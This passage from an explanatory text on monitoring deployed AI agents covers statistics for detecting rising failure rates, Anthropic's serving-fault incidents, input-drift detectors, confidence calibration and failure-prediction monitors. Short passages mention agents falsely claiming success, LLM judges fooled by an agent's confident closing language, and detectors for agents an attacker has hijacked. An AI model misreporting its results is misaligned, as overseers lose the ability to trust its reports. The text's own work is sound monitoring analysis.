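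Here *p*₀ is the old failure rate, *p*₁ is the new one, and δ is the difference between them. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.645 and 0.842 if the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). For a rise from 2% to 3%, the part in the outer brackets is (1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.171)/0.01, or about 37.4, and its square is about 1,400.

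At 100 graded outcomes a day, that takes two weeks. The shop would expect 28 failures in the sample at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 37. If each outcome takes five minutes to grade, the whole sample takes nearly 117 hours. The table compares this rise with a smaller and a larger one.

| New failure rate | Graded outcomes needed | Days at 100 a day | Extra failures by then |
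|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5,230 | 52 | 2,600 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 4% | 390 | 4 | 780 |

The last column counts failures among all 10,000 daily requests beyond those expected at a 2% failure rate. A small rise in that rate does more damage than a large one before the shop is likely to detect it, because as the rise gets smaller, detection time grows faster than the daily damage shrinks. But a crash that stops every refund shows up on the first request.

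The calculation assumes that the shop knows the old rate exactly, that the rate jumped just before the grading began, and that the shop runs a single test at the end. Testing every day would raise the chance of a false alarm. If the old rate is an estimate from a sample, the shop needs about 3,000 outcomes in each sample, according to the standard formula for comparing two samples. Even when all the assumptions hold, the test misses one such rise in five.

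Grading errors also make degradation harder to detect. If graders miss a fifth of the failures and wrongly mark 1% of correct refunds as failures, a rise in the true failure rate from 2% to 3% appears as a smaller rise, from 2.58% to 3.37%. Detecting that rise takes about 2,700 outcomes.

The outcomes must also be independent. Suppose the shop grades requests in groups of ten similar ones, and failures within a group have a correlation of 0.1. By the same formula as for correlated votes, every ten outcomes then provide only as much information as about 5.3 independent ones, so the shop would again need nearly 2,700 outcomes.

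Clustering can make detection much easier if the operator knows which requests to check. Suppose the overall failure rate rises to 3% because the rate on unfamiliar requests goes from 21% to 41%. A random sample of 100 requests a day contains only about five unfamiliar ones. If the shop could identify unfamiliar requests and grade only those, about 30 outcomes would be enough to detect the increase.

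But the overall rate also rises to 3% if the number of unfamiliar requests doubles, as in the earlier example. Grading only unfamiliar requests would then show no change, though a monitor that counts them might detect the increase.

### Six weeks of degraded answers from Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models for users made some of the models' answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in detail.

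| Fault | Models | Started | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Servers sometimes favored words that did not fit, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

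The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

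Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got a series of degraded answers while others noticed nothing.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only in late August. The first fix for the routing fault came 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after it started.

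Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of users first, but it concedes that the evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

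An ordinary evaluation could have revealed little in early August. Suppose a model normally fails 20% of a test's questions, 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers, and every one of those fails. The failure rate rises only to 20.6%. By the NIST formula, detecting that increase would take about 24,000 graded answers, compared with about 70 if 16% of questions went to the wrong servers. Both figures are optimistic, since many misrouted requests probably still got acceptable answers. An evaluation that didn't pass through the faulty routing would have found nothing. Anthropic has since promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

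Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a similar episode in the spring of 2026 to three product changes. The first, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another, on 26 March, was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

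The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers fixed it after 15 days. A third change, an instruction to write shorter answers, had shown no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Again, neither internal use nor the evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and users' reports led to the fixes.

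### Software faults and unfamiliar cases

Neither episode is evidence that models fail on unfamiliar work. Anthropic attributes the 2025 problems entirely to its infrastructure, and an ordinary request could end up on the wrong server. The failures still clustered, but by server and conversation. The reasoning bug occurred in sessions left idle for over an hour, which was unusual for the software's tests but isn't evidence about the model's training data.

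The distinction matters because engineers can undo a software change, but doing so does not help a model that never learned the voucher rule.

An operator can distinguish a serving fault from a rise in unfamiliar requests by rerunning failed requests on a set-up known to work. Suppose the refund agent's failures have risen from 200 to 300 a day. If a serving fault hit 100 more requests at random, about 25 of the 300 would fail again on a healthy server, mostly unfamiliar requests that were already failing before the rise. If the number of unfamiliar requests had doubled instead, about 45 would fail again.

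The operator doesn't have all 300 failures, though. A sample of 1,400 graded outcomes contains about 42, of which three or four would fail again in the first case and six in the second. That difference is too small to tell the two cases apart, so the operator would have to rerun each failure many times or compare failure rates between servers and software versions.

Sometimes both causes contribute. In Wu's fabricated crisis, a software fault put error messages where the model normally received notes, and the model treated them as ordinary input. The most important repair was a small change to the script that kept diagnostic messages out of the notes without altering the model.

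## Can a monitor tell that incoming work has become unfamiliar?

Grading finished requests is a slow way to discover that an agent has got worse. Detecting a rise in the refund agent's failure rate from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400 graded outcomes. An input monitor needs no grades because it examines only what reaches the agent, and it raises an alarm when the incoming work has changed.

Suppose the failure rate rises to 3% because unfamiliar requests go from 5% of traffic to 10%. A program that can recognize unfamiliar requests can detect this change by counting them. By the same NIST formula as before, it would need to check about 150 incoming requests, which the shop receives in 22 minutes.

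A real monitoring program will make mistakes. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar requests and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If unfamiliar requests go from 5% to 10% of the total, the flagged share rises from 8.75% to 12.5%, and detecting that takes about 390 requests, or just under an hour. The program is much less useful for identifying individual failures. On an ordinary day it flags 875 requests, of which 475 are familiar. About 89 of the 875 would fail, so the program flags less than half of the day's 200 failures.

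Whether counting helps at all depends on why the failure rate changes.

| What changes | Requests that look unfamiliar | Overall failure rate | Does the count rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar requests double | 5% → 10% | 2% → 3% | Yes |
| Unfamiliar requests fail on 41% of runs instead of 21% | 5% | 2% → 3% | No |
| 500 familiar requests a day now mention a new kettle | 5% → 10% | 2% | Yes |

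The second row might describe a concept shift, such as a change to the voucher rule that nobody tells the agent about. In the third row, the kettle is new but the ordinary return rules cover it, so the alarm is unnecessary.

### Scores for single requests

The simplest way to recognize an unfamiliar input is to check the model's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the monitor flags inputs for which the highest probability is low. For example, the monitor passes a request if the refund agent gives a 98% probability to refunding the card, but flags it if the agent gives 40% to the card, 35% to a voucher and 25% to a refusal.

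Other monitors measure how far an input is from familiar examples. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs that it treats as similar have similar embeddings. The monitor stores the embeddings of many familiar examples and flags an input if even its nearest neighbors among them are far away. A variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the center of each class and gives more weight to directions in which familiar examples vary little.

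A monitor can also use input likelihood. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it based on the preceding words, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Averaging surprisal over a message can hide the one word that matters. If a 100-word message averages 3 bits per word, raising one word from 3 bits to 15 raises the average only to 3.12.

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tested whether likelihood could give early warning of errors on idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech. On the hardest datasets, average likelihood and other simple scores often failed to predict any errors for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the highest surprisal in the sentence, and measures of how uncertain the model was about each next word, made some errors predictable before the model answered.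 But Mi and colleagues trained their predictor on sentences where they already knew whether the model was wrong, so an operator would need some graded outcomes to set it up.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't reward learning others. The researchers trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a picture from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

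Confidence is an unreliable sign of familiarity because a model can be unsure about a familiar photo that contains two objects and sure about an unfamiliar one. In a language test, a classifier judged how two sentences were related and was right on 96.3% of pairs from the collection it was trained on. Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95% of these familiar pairs passed as familiar, but more than 95% of pairs from a second collection and more than 92% from a third also passed. A score unrelated to familiarity would pass 95% of the unfamiliar pairs.

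A monitor that flags values with low likelihood under the familiar data can flag the wrong ones, because it ignores what the new data looks like. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and new values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is nearly 3,000 times as likely under the familiar curve as under the new one, while a value of 2 is about seven times as likely under the new curve. The monitor still flags −3 before 2, because −3 lies farther out in the familiar curve's tail.

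But an operator mostly wants to know whether the agent will fail, and the agent's confidence can help predict that even if it is a poor guide to where an input came from. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. It measured how often a wrong answer got a higher risk score than a right one. For scores based mainly on the model's uncertainty, this happened 75–76% of the time with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 80–81% with a 4-billion-parameter model. For a score based on distance alone, the figures were 54% and 50%.

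Distance did so badly because its relationship to error varied between tasks. Banking questions with 77 possible labels were far from the reference data and the models often got them wrong, but another unfamiliar set was easy. Some general-knowledge questions resembled the reference data, yet the models gave confident wrong answers. Confidence was also a limited signal, since 30–60% of the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong on the banking questions and a set of financial news topics.

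### When is detection possible?

A detector usually has to learn from familiar examples alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar example in advance. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when this can work. The paper calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best detector available. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

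If the two distributions may overlap, no algorithm can meet this standard. Suppose "Where is my refund?" could be either an ordinary request or part of a new kind of traffic. The best way to classify it depends on how common it is in the new traffic, which a monitor can't learn from familiar examples. Fang and colleagues also prove in an extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), that detection can be impossible even when the distributions don't overlap, depending on the detectors and distributions allowed. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

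*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the standard by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions. Detection still isn't always learnable when the distributions don't overlap, because any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. But it is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can accept everything within τ of a known example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with more examples it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones. Detection is also learnable if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may do well in practice because real data often has properties like these.

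The cases that matter most for agents may lack such a gap. A detector that accepts every ordinary rewording of a familiar request would probably also accept an altered riddle or a return involving the new voucher.

### Comparing two batches of requests

One request is weak evidence of a change in traffic, but a few hundred together can be strong evidence. A two-sample test measures whether a recent window of requests differs from a reference window by more than chance would produce. A widely used example is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are:

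*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/σ)

The score is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and a common choice is the median distance between the examples. With *m* reference requests *x* and *n* recent requests *y*, the test computes

MMD² = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)/(*m*(*m* − 1)) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)/(*mn*)

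The formula adds the average similarity within each window and subtracts twice the average similarity between the windows. The first two sums leave out comparisons of a request with itself. If both windows come from the same distribution, the result is 0 on average.

Chance alone will push MMD² somewhat above or below 0, so the test needs a threshold. A permutation test provides one by pooling all the requests, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputing MMD². After 1,000 shuffles, the monitor raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

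Suppose two requests to the refund agent have a similarity of 0.8 if both are familiar or both are unfamiliar, and 0.2 otherwise. If 5% of requests in the reference window and 10% in the recent one are unfamiliar, the average similarity is 0.743 within the reference window, 0.692 within the recent one and 0.716 between the two. MMD² is then 0.743 + 0.692 − 2 × 0.716 = 0.003. If every recent request were unfamiliar, MMD² would be 1.08. The shop would need about 430 requests in each window to detect a value of 0.003 four times out of five. Real embeddings also reflect tone, length and product, which would make the change harder to detect.

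*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on small images altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. The best method overall tested each of a classifier's output probabilities separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The table shows how often this method detected a change, averaged over different kinds and strengths of change.

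| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Trouble at the edge of the training distribution probably resembles the top row, since it starts with a small share of the traffic.

### Delay and false alarms

A batch test also has to run again and again. If the shop tests every 150 requests and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will get about three false alarms a day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by carrying evidence over from one request to the next:

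*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)))

Here *x*ₜ records whether request *t* is familiar or unfamiliar, *p*₀ is the probability of that result before the change, and *p*₁ is its probability afterwards. The sum starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. Each unfamiliar request adds ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.693, and each familiar one adds ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ −0.054. Before the change the sum tends to fall, but the maximum keeps it from going below 0, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. After the change the sum rises by about 0.02 per request on average.

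A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These are approximate figures for the refund agent, assuming the sum is 0 when the change happens.

| Threshold *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1 day | 200 requests (29 minutes) |
| 6.9 | 1 week | 300 requests (43 minutes) |
| 8.3 | 30 days | 370 requests (53 minutes) |
| 10.8 | 1 year | 490 requests (71 minutes) |

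The trade favors the operator, because making false alarms 365 times rarer multiplies the delay by only about two and a half. The statistician Gary Lorden proposed a criterion for judging detection methods in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he fixed a minimum average time to a false alarm and compared methods by their worst average delay. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as that minimum grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes.

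Those results assume the operator knows both distributions. If unfamiliar requests increase only to 7%, the sum above no longer tends to rise and an alarm takes several times as long, while the refund agent's failure rate goes up to 2.4%. The calculation also treats requests as independent, so a website fault that prompts 50 similar complaints at once could set off a false alarm.

Saeed and colleagues ran several detectors on simulated streams of 200 ordinary items followed by 200 changed ones. The table shows how often three of the detectors raised an alarm with the larger model when every item in the second half came from the changed source.

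| Change | CUSUM on distance | CUSUM on confidence | Test on predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Requests that fit none of the listed topics | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Some answers become much more common than others | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Options reordered, reworded or added | 0% | 8% | 64% |

The distance detector needed only about 11 items to detect new subjects. It could not detect changes to the options, because Saeed and colleagues left the options out of the text they embedded. When some answers became more common, each item still looked ordinary and the model stayed just as confident. Only the test on predicted labels detected this change, after about 36 items. That test compares how often the model chooses each answer in a window of 50 items with how often it chose that answer in the past. On unchanged streams, it raised false alarms 10% of the time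 for this model, twice the intended rate.

### What to count in an agent's work

The voucher might appear only in the order record, so a monitor for the refund agent has to cover tool replies as well as customers' messages. It can also count the agent's tool calls.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of turning an agent's run into numbers so that a detector can recognize agents that an attacker has taken over. One counts the calls to each tool that appeared in the detector's training data, so every run that uses only new tools becomes the same list of zeros. Another records ten features that don't depend on tool names, such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the length of the tools' replies. A third embeds the name and arguments of each tool call as text, which gives a new tool its own position near tools with similar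 names. But it leaves out the tools' replies, where the refund agent would encounter the voucher.

Microsoft monitors requests to an agentic chat system that creates and edits documents for users of its office software. Privacy rules prevent its engineers from reading the requests, so a language model labels each one along 17 dimensions, including intent, tone and type of output. Four more dimensions, such as language and length, are measured directly. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system compares the frequencies of these labels in two sets of requests. For each dimension, it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if no label occurs in both sets. It then divides this distance by the average distance after randomly reassigning one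 set's frequencies among the labels, and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means the frequencies match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

Labels chosen in advance may not suit unfamiliar requests. When Levit and colleagues generated requests from known labels and had the model label them, it usually recovered common emotions but often labeled rarer ones, such as curiosity, as neutral. The model that wrote the requests may have caused some of these errors. Still, if a labeling model tends to put rare cases into common categories, an input monitor that relies on its labels will miss the requests it is most meant to find. For example, a voucher refund request labeled "refund, neutral tone, short" would look like any other refund request.

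*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes embedding the agent's written reasoning as well. In its example, an agent keeps approving 73% of credit applications but its reasons change, which a test on the approval rate would not detect. Because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, the proposal treats a large shift in it as a reason for review.

### Alarms that don't matter

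Incoming work changes all the time, and most changes may do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their method detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The method also detected a difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right, which didn't affect accuracy either.

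How often a detector raises an alarm doesn't indicate how much accuracy will fall. In the streams that Saeed and colleagues tested, the distance detector responded equally often to new subjects and to requests outside the listed topics. The larger model's accuracy was 91% on ordinary tasks. It fell to 56% on banking questions, one of the new subjects, but only to 86% when half the requests fit none of the listed topics.

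Some changes are hard to classify as harmful or harmless. Saeed and colleagues write that making some answers more common did not reduce accuracy for either model. They also report that the larger model scored 87.4% when the imbalance was strongest, compared with 91.4% on ordinary tasks. But the ordinary tasks were a different mix, so the comparison can't show whether the imbalance caused the drop.

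Someone usually has to grade a few results to find out whether a change is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish recent inputs from old ones, then checking the model's answers on the inputs the classifier most confidently labels recent. For the refund agent, 30 such requests would contain about six failures if they were like the earlier unfamiliar ones, and probably none if they were about the kettle. Because the sample is chosen to be least like the old requests, it can show whether the new requests are a problem but not how much the overall failure rate has risen.

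### Past traffic as the reference

An input monitor would naturally compare incoming work with the model's training data, but developers seldom release that data. Even researchers who train a model further can't be sure what its earlier training included. Saeed and colleagues treated the banking questions as new because they had kept them out of their own training, but the questions come from a public dataset that the model's developer may have used.

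A test set isn't necessarily a good substitute. Levit and colleagues compared Microsoft's hand-made test requests for creating Excel files with a week of real traffic from April 2026. The hand-made set scored only 0.284 for its match to the traffic, while an artificial set built to imitate the traffic scored 0.917. A language model gave the agent an average accuracy grade of 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the artificial one. A monitor that used the hand-made set as its reference would have raised an alarm on an ordinary week.

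Most operators therefore have to compare today's traffic with past traffic. This shows whether the work has changed, but not whether the model was familiar with the original work. If 5% of requests have been unfamiliar since the shop deployed the agent, that share is the same in past and current traffic, so the monitor raises no alert, however often those requests fail.

A monitor's ability to detect a change also depends on which past traffic it uses for comparison. Suppose unfamiliar requests rise from 5% to 10% over 100 days, and the monitor compares each day with the one before. The daily increase is about five requests, which is hard to detect when chance alone typically produces a difference of about 30 between two days. A fixed reference from before the rise would make the change obvious, but it would also raise alarms every December, when customers return gifts.

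A monitor that compares incoming requests with past traffic can't detect unfamiliarity caused by a change of model. If the operator switches to a model with different training data, some requests that were familiar to the old model may be unfamiliar to the new one, even though the requests themselves haven't changed.

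## Can a monitor tell that an agent is failing when nothing has crashed?

An input monitor can't detect that the refund agent has got worse at handling the same requests, for instance because nobody told the agent that the voucher rule had changed. To detect that, a monitor has to examine the agent's work. It can use the agent's confidence, the steps of the run or the finished result. The operator can also grade a sample by hand.

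### Confidence that matches only the average

An agent can state how likely it is to have succeeded, or a program can compute a confidence score from the probabilities the model gave its words. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured the ratings' calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

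If a refund agent handles 98% of requests correctly and reports 98% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for finding failures (its AUROC is 0.5), because it is the same whether the agent is right or wrong. If the agent instead reported 99% on familiar requests and 79% on unfamiliar ones, and those figures matched its accuracy on each group, it would still be perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC would be 0.74.

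Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the τ-bench customer-service test but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The Princeton tracker describes this as stagnation, which understates the improvement on τ-bench. In its table of 15 agents, calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but discrimination scores (AUROC) range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest AUROC.

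Calibration is easier to improve than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, because an operator can lower every confidence by the same rule without knowing which answers are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 was right on 53% of 554 placements in a collaborative task, but its average confidence, computed from its word probabilities, was 97%. Rescaling lowered that average to 53%, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, went from 0.64 to 0.62, a difference that chance could explain.

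Training an agent to predict its own failures has a similar result. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), four training methods raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only answer format. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual success rate of about 6% per step. Much of the gain in calibration therefore came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

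Without correction, agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Estimates made before a run tended to distinguish success from failure better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests this may be because agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

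Confidence at the end of a run worked much better in research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for answers and rate their confidence at every step. The last rating had an average AUROC of 0.85. No confidence measure had an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at the 90% point. Agents often switched to a new line of search, on average 8.5 times per run in the hardest browsing test, so a low rating in the middle often concerned a search that the agent later abandoned. The last rating may have been so informative because an agent can compare a finished answer with every condition in the question. An agent that doesn't know the voucher rule can't check the form of a refund in this way.

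Clustered failures are especially hard to detect by asking the model the same question several times and comparing its answers. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes committed failures, in which a model settles on a wrong approach early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles. A committed model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, so its consistency looks like confidence. Word probabilities from a single run can still reveal some committed failures. In those cases, probabilities from early in the reasoning predict failure best, and adding later ones makes the prediction worse.

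Measurements from inside the model may be more informative. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several ways of computing confidence in nine combinations of model and environment. Methods that used internal activity did best in all nine, and the overall probability of the output was the weakest measure. But an operator who rents a closed model can't see its internal activity.

### Warnings from a partial run

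A monitor can also learn what failing runs look like. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one that estimates, after every step, the chance that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. A program first extracts the step's action, the tool, its arguments, the result and any status code. A small network then sorts the step into learned categories, and a second network makes the estimate from the sequence of steps so far.

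Training the monitor requires only the final outcomes of past runs. With a horizon of three steps, the last four steps of each failed run count as examples of danger, and all other steps count as safe. The researchers set the alarm threshold using separate successful runs, aiming to flag at most 10% of them. The table gives the results on test runs with the monitor set to predict eventual failure, however far off.

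| Benchmark | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average share of a failed run remaining at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 88% | 11% | 62% |

The last column counts a missed failure as zero. With a three-step horizon, the monitor flagged 99.7% of failed τ²-Bench runs, but on average only 16.5% of the run remained by then. A large language model that scored steps without any training ranked them much less accurately than the monitor did.

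Every test task had also appeared in other runs used for training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how the monitor performs on new tasks or agents, which is what an operator worried about unfamiliar requests most needs to know.

### Recognizing a hard task is not recognizing a failing run

A monitor can score well in tests like these just by learning which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two repairs to Django, a program for building websites. An agent solved one on nine of ten attempts and the other on one of ten. A monitor that ignores the runs and rates every attempt at the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but only 0.5, no better than chance, within either task.

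In their larger collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different tasks or models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early warnings scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. This held for their own monitors, published monitors, and probes of the model's internal activity. In one collection the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, while in another it stayed at chance. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that internal activity predicts eventual failure before an agent's behavior does. Both findings could be true if internal activity mostly reflects how hard the task is.

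PrefixGuard may have benefited in the same way. On τ²-Bench, a program that used only the outcomes of other runs of the same task had a median AUROC of 0.855.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to do with the warning. To decide whether to stop a run halfway, the monitor has to distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, early stopping helped only once the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. To decide which requests should go to staff, the monitor only has to identify the hard tasks. If 105 refund requests fail on every attempt, there are no successful runs of them to compare with.

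But a monitor can learn that voucher requests are hard only after some have failed and somebody has graded them. A voucher introduced last week will have few or no graded failures. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), whose method also learns from past outcomes when to warn, notes that the monitor may need to be refitted when the agent or field of work changes.

### Training only on healthy runs

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trains a monitor on successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The monitor predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as a numerical summary of its text, the probabilities of its words, its delay, and whether it returned an error. It adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM, the method used earlier to count unfamiliar requests, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a level that healthy runs seldom reach.

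In nine sets of runs with real tools and deliberately inserted faults, the monitor detected 48–100% of loops but only 0–20% of cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Loops are easier to detect because they make the agent behave oddly, while an agent working from the wrong document can behave quite normally. An agent that paid a refund in cash when it should have issued a voucher would probably look normal too.

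The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.53 and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator who switches models therefore has to collect healthy runs from the new one before relying on the monitor.

### Checking the result

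Dubey's simplest checks did better than the monitor. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools returned. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. The first caught 60% of failures, and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms among 63 successful runs. The monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63 successful runs. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures from the same set of runs, so 120 later runs give a fairer test. In those, the first check caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%, again with no false alarms.

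Asking a second language model to review the run is easier to set up but less reliable, even apart from any errors it shares with the agent. Advani tested five such judges with five prompt styles on runs in which the agent might have falsely claimed success. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on τ²-Bench, because the judges relied on the agent's confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it was not trained on.

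Checking runs against written rules can reveal mistakes in runs that look successful. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs from τ²-Bench against five of the shop's rules, one of which limits where a refund may go. Of the 94 failed runs, 19 broke at least one rule, as did 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had graded as successful. Six of those 21 broke the refund rule. But the other 75 failed runs broke none, so rules like these can't replace grading.

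For the invented shop, a rule might limit the refund in each form of payment to what the customer paid in that form. This would block a cash refund for the mug bought with a voucher, even if the amount is right. Somebody has to write the rule, and the program has to read the original payment from the order record instead of relying on what the agent reports.

### Numbers that must add up

Sometimes a program can detect a wrong result without knowing the right one, because correct results have to satisfy some relation. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use this idea in a system called SilentGuard. It protects agents that query databases through an API, the interface that one program offers to others. Their main rule is

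count with a condition + count with its opposite = count without the condition

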